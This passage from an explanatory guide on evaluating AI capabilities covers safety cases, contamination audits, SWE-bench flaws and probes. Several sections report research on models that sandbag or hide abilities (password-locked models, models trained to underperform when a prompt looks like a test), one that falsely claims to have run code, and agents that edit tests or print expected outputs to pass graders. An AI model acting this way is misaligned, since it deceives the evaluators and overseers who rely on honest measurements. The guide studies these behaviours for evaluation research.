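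Testing on new items exposes this kind of copying. If the opponent had varied its moves, a model that had memorised one game would soon have lost. If one worked solution raises a model's score on hundreds of different programming problems, the solution can't have contained all the answers, but it may have taught the model a format or a useful habit. Training Llama 3.1 8B on one programming example raised its score on the reasoning tasks by 10 points, as much as training on a reasoning example did. Training on other tasks may not bring out a hidden ability at all. Examples from other tasks did not raise Oak's hacking score.

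The most direct check is to give the same training to a model that lacks the ability. If it improves just as much, the training probably taught the ability to both models. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use this comparison in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* to look for hidden habits in models, such as claiming to have run code they never ran. They train only a small random share of the adjustable weights, so the model has little room to learn anything new.

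When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of these weights, a Qwen model with that habit reached 64% of its fully trained level. For two habits that it did not seem to have, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%. Training all the weights removed the difference, because the model could then learn any of the three. The study tested habits rather than abilities and did not establish the method's error rates. The comparison model should also be about as good at learning as the tested one. If it learns more slowly, an ability that the tested model learned during training will look like one it already had.

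For some decisions, how much training an ability takes matters more than whether the model already had it. If training on one example is enough to produce a dangerous ability, anyone who can fine-tune the model can easily get it.

### How far a measured sensitivity carries over

Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that hides an ability for some other reason. A password is a simple switch, and their models had recently practised the hidden skill. When they trained small models that were locked from the start, instead of locking them later, unlocking took two to four times as much data. A password also reveals only what a prompt could bring out, so password-locked models can't show what better tools would add.

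Finke and colleagues make the objection more strongly, arguing that success on a model that is easy to unlock is weak evidence that the method works. They built a model that withholds the hard security flaws and is harder to unlock. It has no password, but the flaws appear in its private reasoning about as often as in the original model's, which shows that it still finds them. The table gives the share of hard flaws each model reported before and after three short courses of training.

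| Model | Before training | Ordinary chat | Chat in pirate English | A weaker model's answers to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest original | 71% | 32% | 29% | 24% |
| Password-locked | 1% | 31% | 42% | 61% |
| Sturdier | 0% | 3% | 3% | 8% |

All three training courses partly unlocked the password-locked model but barely affected the sturdier one. An evaluator who had measured the test's sensitivity on the password-locked model would have badly overestimated it for the sturdier one. The training also harmed the honest model, which reported fewer than half as many flaws afterwards. A low score after training can therefore mean that the training damaged the ability, so the sturdier model's 3% to 8% should be compared with the honest model's 24% to 32% after training. After eight times as much ordinary chat training, the sturdier model reported 40% of the hard flaws.

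A method can also work on one kind of lock and fail on another. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) tests a method that changes a model's activations as it runs. The method finds the direction in which activations differ between honest and underperforming runs, then sets the model's position along it to the honest value. This recovered 94% to 101% of the performance gap in eleven password-locked models, and about as much in models trained with rewards to do badly when a prompt looked like a test. It failed on a model with a differently built lock, and a direction found for one kind of lock did not work on another. The method also needs examples of honest behaviour to copy, which may not exist for an unfamiliar model.

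Eleven successes out of eleven would normally put the test's sensitivity at 76% or more. But all eleven models had the same kind of lock, so they provide little more evidence about other kinds than a single control would.

An evaluator can allow for this in the calculation. Suppose a method has a sensitivity of 0.95 on password-locked models, and a model without the ability never passes. The evaluator thinks that if the tested model is hiding the ability, there is a 30% chance it does so in some other way, which the method would detect only 20% of the time.

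- overall sensitivity: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.725
- likelihood ratio of a failure: 1 − 0.725 = 0.275
- posterior probability from even odds: 0.275 / 1.275 = 0.22

After the failed test, the model has a 22% chance of having the ability, compared with 5% if the 0.95 had applied fully to this model. Testing the method on other kinds of lock could replace the 20% with a measurement, but the 30% would remain a judgement about the model being tested.

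## When a developer may say that a model lacks a capability

A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and with what protections, when a failed test gives only a probability that the model lacks a capability. Developers often cite failed tests to argue that a model is not capable enough to do serious harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reasoning from such tests to that conclusion, using cyberattacks as the example.

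Their template is for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The method began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers are meant to keep the case up to date until the system goes out of service. A developer could argue that safeguards prevent harm, or that the model would behave well even though it could do harm. In the simplest safety case, called an inability argument, the developer argues that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards.

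### The inability argument, step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. The harm needs a capability. The developer lists the ways in which the model could help cause serious damage, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For example, someone without technical training might use the model to find and exploit security flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer tests at least the easiest routes to serious harm, because a model that cannot help with those probably cannot help with harder ones.
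2. Proxy tasks stand for the capability. Here they are hacking puzzles, with a pass mark based on how well apprentices do.
3. The model scores below the pass mark.
4. The elicitation was sufficient, so the score reflects what the attacker could get out of the model.

Goemans and colleagues list evidence for each step, and also "defeaters", which are reasons the step might fail.

| Step | Evidence for it | How it can fail |
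|---|---|---|
| The harm needs a capability | Risk analysis checked by outside experts | Some attack methods are secret, and some are new |
| Proxy tasks stand for it | Trials with people of each skill level; expert opinion | The developer picks tasks the model does badly, or volunteers try less hard than real attackers |
| The model fails them | Test results and independent review | Mistakes in running or interpreting the test |
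| The elicitation was sufficient | Transcripts, fine-tuning, comparison with the best public agents | Attackers have better methods or data, or the model is sandbagging |

A developer cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. That plan fails if the developer has published the model's weights, since other people will have copies. It may also fail because withdrawing a successful product is expensive.

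How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker. Modest effort may be enough to match what an amateur could get from the model. To match a government, evaluators need the best known tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and should continue until more work brings little improvement. Even then, a government might get more from the model by fine-tuning it on a private collection of security flaws. Positive controls, such as password-locked models, can show how often the evaluators' methods would find a hidden ability.

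The template treats each claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions attach probabilities. For example, if a developer is 90% confident in each of the four steps, and the steps are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If any step fails, the model may still lack the capability, but the argument no longer shows that it does.

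### Why failing an easier task is better evidence

A developer can make the argument stronger by testing for something much easier than the harmful task. Suppose that a model capable of a full attack on a company network completes one in only 30% of attempts. Suppose it would also find a simple flaw in a short program 98% of the time, and that models incapable of the full attack find the flaw 60% of the time. Starting from even odds:

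| | Full attack | Simple flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Passes if capable of the attack | 30% | 98% |
| Passes if not capable of it | 0% | 60% |
| Chance that it is capable after a failure | 41% | 5% |
| Chance that it is capable after a pass | 100% | 62% |

Failing a task that is easier than the harmful one is much stronger evidence of inability than failing the harmful task itself, because a model capable of the harmful task would almost never fail the easier one. The gap in difficulty between the two tasks is a safety margin. This inference holds only if the harmful task requires the skill that the easier task tests. A model that is very good at some hard tasks but erratic at easy ones could fail the easier task and still be able to do the harmful one.

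However, passing an easy task shows very little. As models improve and start passing the easy tasks, developers have to use harder ones, on which failure is weaker evidence of inability. Arguments that a model lacks a capability therefore tend to get weaker as they start to matter more.

A developer can also leave a margin between the model's score and the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60% and the test understates a model's ability by 40 points. A model that scores 10% would still be below the pass mark, but one that scores 55% would not. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* similarly says that confidence should fall as results approach the threshold. Near the threshold, small doubts about whether the tasks are realistic, where the threshold should be or whether the model is sandbagging could change the conclusion. For more capable systems, the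 institute expects developers to need other arguments too, such as evidence that safeguards prevent misuse.

The margin also has to allow for better tools and prompting, because people may go on using a model long after it is tested. Barnett and Thiergart give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. If the pass mark had been 60%, the first result would have left a margin of 55 points, but the model would have passed with the new scaffold.

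The size of the margin should depend on whether the developer can test again. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict access if necessary, so the margin has to last only until the next test. If the weights are public, the margin has to cover every later improvement. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate either margin. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda drawn up with more than 100 conference participants, calls for better quantitative methods so that developers would not need such large margins.

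A safety margin for one model may not hold for the next. Some companies assume that if a model fails precursor tasks, which are easier than the dangerous ones, they can safely train somewhat more capable models before testing again. Barnett and Thiergart object that the precursor ability and the dangerous one may appear together, for example if one improvement in training produces both.

### Whether tests can set an upper limit

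Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do, since a model that has exploited a security flaw can certainly exploit flaws of that kind. They object only to using evaluations to set upper bounds, because better elicitation might turn a failure into a success. A model might also learn a missing skill from material it reads while working. Partial competence at several steps of a dangerous task is therefore hard to interpret, since evaluators cannot easily predict whether the model would learn the rest.

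Barnett and Thiergart concede that, to assess the risk of misuse, evaluators need to find only what potential misusers could get a model to do, not everything it could ever do. Evaluators may even have an advantage over these people, because they can fine-tune the model and test versions without safety training. That advantage disappears if attackers steal the weights or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart still considered it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important threats or abilities.

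Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how badly particular models could score on some measure of harm in a particular deployment. The bound may not hold for other users, tools or deployments. The post also distinguishes two kinds of elicitation that use similar techniques for different purposes.

*Human-bounding elicitation* sets an upper bound on what people could do with a model. A red team stands in for the attackers, and the bound holds if the team is at least as capable as they are. Redwood Research imagines 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors would probably be more numerous and more skilled. If someone publishes a better scaffold, the red team can use it as well as the attackers. The same team could not stand in for everyone who might work on a model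 with public weights. The bound also holds only while the deployment conditions stay the same, so the developer has to repeat the evaluation when they change.

*Generalization-bounding elicitation* puts an upper bound on what the model itself might do if deployment brought out behaviour that testing had not. This is harder because the developer has to argue that the model is not sandbagging or that training would stop it. Training can stop sandbagging only if it penalises poor performance. For that, human examples must be at least as good as the model's best work, or human graders must be able to recognise that work. On a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to imitate the experts could make them worse. For superhuman abilities, there may be no good examples.

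On misuse, Redwood Research's account answers much of the objection. A developer can reasonably claim that amateurs using the hosted model and published tools could not carry out a certain attack, if a stronger red team has tried and failed. The developer has to specify the users, their access, their budget and their methods, and the claim lapses if any of these changes significantly. The red team's failure does not establish the much broader claim that the model cannot carry out the attack. The two sides hold similar views on assessing what an uncooperative model could do by itself. Barnett and Thiergart consider reliable assessment impossible with current methods, and Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation a messy empirical question.

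### What developers promise about elicitation

A developer that makes a claim about what attackers can get a model to do must explain why its testers are a fair substitute for those attackers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, checked the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. One criterion was how well each policy justifies the claim that the company's elicitation is thorough enough to match realistic attackers.

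OpenAI scored 90% on this criterion for describing several elicitation strategies in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75% because they acknowledged the need to match attackers and listed some methods but gave no quantities. Five companies scored 0%. Policies were weaker on accounting for later improvements such as fine-tuning and scaffolding. Anthropic and Microsoft led with 50%. Microsoft, for example, had promised to re-evaluate models at least every six months to account for such improvements. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

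No company scored above 25% on letting outsiders vet or help design its evaluations. These scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice. But they show that most policies give outsiders little basis for judging whether the developer tried hard enough to elicit a capability when a model failed a test.

### Two decisions by Anthropic

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model had reached the danger threshold that required these protections, but its policy also required them for any model that the company had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" that threshold. This put the burden of proof on the claim that a model lacked the dangerous capabilities.

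Anthropic concluded that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need AI Safety Level 3 protections. It started preparing them anyway because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a sister model to Opus 4, under the lower standard after the same evaluation process.

By September 2026, the company was dealing with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has reached CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It has reached CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 treats the model as having reached CB-1, as a precaution, and rules out CB-2 "with some uncertainty".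 Some of the evidence was:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58, against an expert average of 0.22 |
| Experts' ratings of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 from the biologists; no expert gave a 4, the level of a world-leading expert |
| Planning exercise on an engineered crop disease | Graders could not reliably tell specialist teams from generalist ones |

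The model did well on both virology tests, which are relevant to CB-1. The argument that it lacks the CB-2 capability rests largely on weaknesses that experts noticed. The model had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Some of this evidence may be an artefact of the test. To avoid refusals, the red teams generally used an earlier version of the model without its safety training, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the weaknesses may be more pronounced in that version. That version also occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic does not think this affected its conclusions much.

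The planning exercise is also less reassuring than the experts' ratings. All five teams had the model's help, and the specialist teams did only slightly better overall. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Generalists with the model had apparently overcome most of their disadvantage against ordinary specialists. This suggests that the model was closer to the CB-2 threshold than the ratings implied, but it does not show that the model had crossed it, because CB-2 concerns world-leading specialists.

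In 2025 Anthropic added protections to Opus 4 because it could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold. In 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold but still kept the expanded biology safeguards it had chosen for the previous Mythos model. Both decisions limited the damage that a wrong judgement about a model's abilities could do.

In November 2026, Anthropic ruled out CB-2 again, for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews each of these system cards, quotes the evidence from a new planning exercise. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that it was unclear what score would have changed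 it. Without that score, outsiders cannot tell how large the margin was. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists updates to the thresholds for new weapons and for automated AI research, so a decision made before the updates may not be comparable with one made after them.

Mowshowitz disputed the decision on automated AI research. One of Anthropic's tests for that threshold is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's AI progress. Days before the system card came out, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's internal research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The threshold requires the speed-up to be sustained, and METR may not have measured exactly the same thing. If it did, its estimates are too close to the threshold to rule out a doubling.

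## Finding out why a model passed

Suppose a program is just a table of every question on a test and its correct answer. The program would get full marks, but it couldn't answer any question outside the table. A system with the ability the test was meant to measure would get the same score.

Language models are rarely pure lookup tables, but they can pass a test without the intended ability in several ways:

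| Shortcut | What the model does | Control most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised items | Recalls the answer to a question from its training data | Newly written items |
| Cues in the answers | Picks the longer or more cautious option | A baseline that gets only the answers |
| A narrower trick | Adds up every number in a word problem | Pairs of items that differ only in what should matter |
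| Exploiting the grader | Writes a program that just prints the expected outputs | Reading the transcript |

Shortcuts lower a test's specificity. Suppose a model with the ability passes with probability 0.9, and a model without it passes by a shortcut with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so a pass raises the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to only 60%. If the evaluator switches to fresh items on which the shortcut fails, a model without the ability might pass with probability 0.05. The ratio is then 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, and a pass raises the probability from 50% to about 95%. More items of the old kind would add little, because the same shortcut would work on them too.

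### Withholding the question

The easiest control is to test how well a simple program does without seeing the question. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tried this on TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its current version has 790 questions, each with one true answer and one false one. The researchers reduced every answer to six features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its length, its average word length and how varied its words are. A linear classifier using only these features labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the count of negations, it got 62.5%.

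Some benchmarks leak much more. In HaluEval QA, which tests whether a model can spot made-up answers, the same six features gave an AUROC of 0.973. The made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. A later benchmark, HaluBench, has the same flaw because 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples come from HaluEval QA.

A baseline like this shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a particular model uses it. A model that scores 70% on TruthfulQA may only be counting negations. One that scores 95% must be using more than negation counts, though it could be relying on a subtler cue.

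To test whether the cues mislead classifiers, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answer was long, hedged and negative and the true one was short and positive. A second model and then a person checked the pairs. The researchers trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA, each using a different language model's internal representation of the answers. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B picked the true answer in 26.7% of the reversed pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When trained on a version of TruthfulQA with most of the cues removed, it got 45.0%. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly with this change, so the cues had misled some of them but perhaps not all.

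The baseline can also make a test look worse than it is. TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, so a true answer often naturally begins with "No". Namjoo and colleagues cite another team that trained a language model to choose between the answers without seeing the question, and the model reached 83%. But a language model may recognise that one of the two statements is false, which is close to what the test is meant to measure.

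A baseline near 50% doesn't show that the test is free of cues either, because some cues appear only when the question and answer are together. For example, the right answer may be one that tends to repeat a word from the question.

### Writing new items

A model can't have memorised test items written after its training ended. The best-known example of such a test is GSM1k, a set of 1,000 school arithmetic problems written to match an older benchmark, GSM8K, in how often people solve the problems, the number of steps and the size of the answers. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reports that some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, while the most advanced ones showed little or no gap.

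A gap like this can mean that the models had memorised the old problems, that they had adapted to the style of those problems, or that the new problems are harder in some way that nobody controlled for. As an easy check, Braun proposes training a classifier to tell the old problems from the new ones by their text alone. If the classifier succeeds, the sets are not well matched and the gap is harder to interpret.

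New test items can also fail to reveal that a model relies on a narrow trick if they are written in the same way as the old ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied a form of contamination (the presence of test items, or close copies, in training data) in which a training example poses the same problem as a test item in different words. They searched about 260 gigabytes of the published training data for the model Olmo 3. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

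The researchers then split MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, into two halves. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on both. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When they mixed in duplicates at a more realistic rate, 4 in every 10,000 training examples, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. *Hubble* (2025) reports a similar effect from inserting test items into pretraining data. On one task where an ordinary model scored close to zero, models trained on some of the items scored above 50% even on the items left out of their training data.

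Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation because the gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks. The evidence that they did not carry over is weak for MuSR, because the related benchmark, a set of detective puzzles, may have been too hard to show any improvement. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, and guessing would score about 24%.

Whether shallow generalisation counts as a shortcut depends on what the evaluator claims the model can do. A model that has learned to solve MuSR-style stories can solve new stories of that kind. To support a claim about reasoning in general, the evaluator needs new items of a different design.

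### Rewording old items

Rewording an old item takes less work than writing a new one. A model that has memorised the original wording should do worse on a paraphrase, while a model that can solve the problem should do about as well. However, paraphrasing can change how hard an item is.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found a large change of this kind on HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the likeliest continuation of a short passage. Models with no deliberate contamination scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrased version. Attributing the whole drop to memorisation would flag nearly every model, so Xiao and Cheng subtract the drop that a clean model shows. If a model scores 80% on the original items and 55% on the paraphrases, and a clean model loses 21 points, only 4 of the 25 lost points are evidence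 of memorisation.

They tried the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. It flagged 75% of the models trained on the original test items in the standard way, and neither of the two models trained only on legitimate material. With only two correct negatives, the specificity could still be as low as 22%, by the formula for positive controls. The method also missed every model trained on the *paraphrased* test, because those models had memorised the paraphrases instead of the original items. Comparing their scores on the paraphrases and on newly written items revealed the contamination, with a gap of 33 points.

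Among 47 publicly released models, scoring by paraphrases instead of originals barely changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.997). This is reassuring for comparing models, but less so for judging whether a model can do the task, because contamination that affects every model equally doesn't change the ranking. Subtracting a reference model's drop in score from the tested model's drop can also hide any contamination the two models share.

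Rewording can also make items easier. *RePro* (2026) rewrites competition mathematics problems and uses formal proofs to check that the new versions are valid. One small model, Qwen2-1.5B, lost 21 points on the easiest level, but some models improved, often because the new versions stated the conditions more clearly or depended less on a diagram. The rewriting itself can therefore cause either a drop or a rise in scores.

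A model that has memorised a test's answers may still pass after mild changes to the test. *Reveree* (2026) renamed hacking puzzles and paraphrased their descriptions. On puzzles from picoCTF, a contest for students, no model's success rate changed by more than 5 points. Yet models could recall the answers to those puzzles from the descriptions alone. The changes did not alter the correct answers, so a recalled answer was still right.

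### Changing the answer

A stricter control changes an item as little as possible while still changing the right answer, as in the earlier check that replaced 23 + 34 with 24 + 34. A model that has memorised the first sum, or that responds to a cue common to both questions, will get only one of them right.

It makes sense to give credit only when the model gets both questions right. With two options per question, a guesser gets both right 25% of the time, and a model that gives the same answer to both never does. The stricter rule also lowers a capable model's score. A model that gets each question right 90% of the time, independently, gets both right 81% of the time.

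*LastingBench* (2025) used this approach on questions about a passage of text. It kept the passage unchanged and had a language model rewrite each question to contradict the original. The tested models could reply "I don't know", because some of the new questions had no answer. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the rewritten questions.

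That figure may overstate memorisation. If a rewrite accidentally left the original answer correct, the model was right to give it, so someone has to check the pairs by hand. Pairs also control only for the cues their author held constant. If every rewritten question contains the word "not", a model can learn to change its answer whenever it sees that word.

### Reading the successful runs

Evaluators often read transcripts to find out why a model failed, but they need to read transcripts of successful runs too. These can show that an agent found the solution online, edited the tests or wrote code that works only for the inputs the grader uses, none of which is visible in the score.

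Once evaluators know about an exploit, they can block it. Some programming benchmarks use bugs that people have already fixed, so the project's later history contains the fix. The research group Epoch AI deletes this history and cuts off network access before it runs the model, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

A suspicious transcript is strong evidence that the model took a shortcut. One with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence of ability, because a model can recall an answer without saying so and then write a plausible derivation.

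### How much contamination an audit can detect

Other audits look for contamination more directly, for example by checking whether a model predicts the text of test items suspiciously well. If such an audit finds nothing, either the benchmark is clean or the audit was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how to tell which. Their approach starts with some items that the model has certainly seen in training and similar items that it has not. The auditor scores both groups and calculates the efficacy of the score:

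efficacy = difference between the two average scores / standard deviation among unseen items

The smallest share of leaked items that the audit would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, is then approximately:

smallest detectable share = 2.486 / (efficacy × √number of items)

| Efficacy | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | none | none | 79% | 35% |
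| 0.25 | 99% | 44% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 4% |

"None" means the audit would probably miss contamination even if every item had leaked. Halving the detectable share takes four times as many items.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the audit's efficacy is 0.25. The audit can reliably detect contamination only if at least 31% of the items have leaked. If 25% have leaked, and the model gets all of those right and 60% of the others, it scores 70% instead of 60%. The audit could easily miss the leak that caused this ten-point gain.

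How easily a leak can be detected depends on the form in which the test items leaked. Shihab and colleagues further trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on data that included four copies each of some reading-test items. They measured how far scores on seen and unseen items moved apart, compared with the same training without the test items. The standardised gap was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with the words shuffled. Training on the answers alone left no detectable trace.

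The formula underestimates how many items are needed when its answer is only a few dozen. In all nine set-ups that passed the researchers' validity checks, using that many items gave less than the intended 80% chance of detection, and in one case only 1%. Simulating the actual test gave better estimates. Outsiders rarely know which items a closed model has seen, so they usually can't measure the efficacy.

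### Looking for familiarity inside the model

A model's activations might differ on items it has seen before. Braun tests for this by using probes to distinguish items the model may have seen from reference items it probably hasn't. A probe can use any difference between the two sets, including topic and length, so Braun measures how much more separable the sets are than their surface differences would explain.

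The method has four main steps:

1. Collect twice as many reference items as suspect items, similar enough that a classifier can't tell the two sets apart by their text.
2. Record the activations before the answer appears. Later activations may reflect whether the model can answer the question, and a difference in difficulty could then look like memorisation.
3. Train a probe at every layer and see how its accuracy changes with depth.
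4. Split some of the reference items into two groups whose surface differences are about as large as those between the suspect and reference sets. Repeat the measurement on these groups and subtract the result.

In the last step, the model has seen neither group, so anything the probes detect comes from surface differences. If accuracy still rises with depth after accounting for those differences, that would suggest contamination.

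So far the method has not detected any. Four comparisons on well-matched text found nothing. Braun drew no conclusion from WikiMIA, a popular benchmark for detecting training data, because a classifier using only the text could separate the seen and unseen items with about 86% accuracy.

The most informative test used models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated by inserting randomly selected items from PIQA, a test of physical common sense, into the training data 7 or 50 times. One of Braun's four comparisons gave an apparently strong result (p = 0.0075), but it was for items inserted 7 times, and items inserted 50 times gave no significant result. The correction for surface differences was also very noisy, and allowing for that noise raised p to 0.0745.

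These models were in effect positive controls, and the method missed the contamination in all of them. A negative result for another model would therefore be very weak evidence that the model had not been trained on the test. Braun leaves open whether language models carry any usable signal of familiarity.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, one of the best-known programming benchmarks, turned out to have both kinds of error. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the grader then runs two sets of tests, one to check that the model's fix works and another to check that nothing else has broken.

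Some of the original tests rejected correct solutions, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, three engineers per problem. The 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified, which developers soon adopted as a standard measure of progress. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

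The first is that many tests still rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

| Flaw | Share of audited problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require details of one particular solution | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% |
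| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. A model could fix the bug and still fail because it gave the function a different name. In another problem, the original fix addressed three bugs and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one.

OpenAI picked problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If all the other problems were sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4% of the 500. Even that is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

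The second reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns to draw out details they could know only from training. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the human-written fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID number. This shows that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but not how many of their passes depended on it.

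The two flaws make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the 500-problem benchmark, slightly more than the 6 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

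On problems like these, a pass can be evidence that a model lacks the skill being tested. Suppose a skilled model that has never seen the fix passes 5% of the time, by guessing the required name, while a less skilled model that has memorised the fix passes 50% of the time. If these are the only two possibilities, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. If both were equally likely beforehand, a pass lowers the probability that the model is the skilled one from 50% to about 9%.

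OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a newer, similar benchmark. OpenAI's contamination check found leaked problems there too, but fewer, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. For the longer term, OpenAI favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade. Such tasks are less likely to leak and don't depend on one rigid set of tests, but they cost much more to produce and score.

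## What a probe's accuracy shows about the model

A task test scores only a model's output. Researchers train a probe on the activations themselves, so a high score can look like direct evidence of what the model knows. Suppose a linear probe tells past-tense sentences from present-tense ones with 95% accuracy. People might conclude any of three things from this, and each needs different evidence:

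| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Tense can be decoded from the activations | The probe does better on new sentences than it would by memorising, or with an untrained model |
| The model represents tense in a usable form | A simple probe learns it from few examples, and still works on other kinds of text |
| The model uses tense | Changing the information inside the model changes its behaviour as predicted, and random changes of the same size do not |

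Belinkov notes that early papers often used words such as "readability" and "quality" without defining them, and mostly assumed that the model used whatever the probe found.

### How much the probe can memorise

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the task by itself instead of revealing something about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Such a probe could score well just by recognising the word "dog" and remembering that it is usually a noun. Their control task measures how much a probe can memorise in this way:

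1. List every distinct word in the data.
2. Give each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so that "dog" might become an adverb.
3. Label every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
5. Test it on new sentences and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task.

selectivity = task accuracy − control accuracy

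The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising a tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which have extra layers and so can learn more complicated rules.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
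| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the large multilayer probe could memorise almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%.

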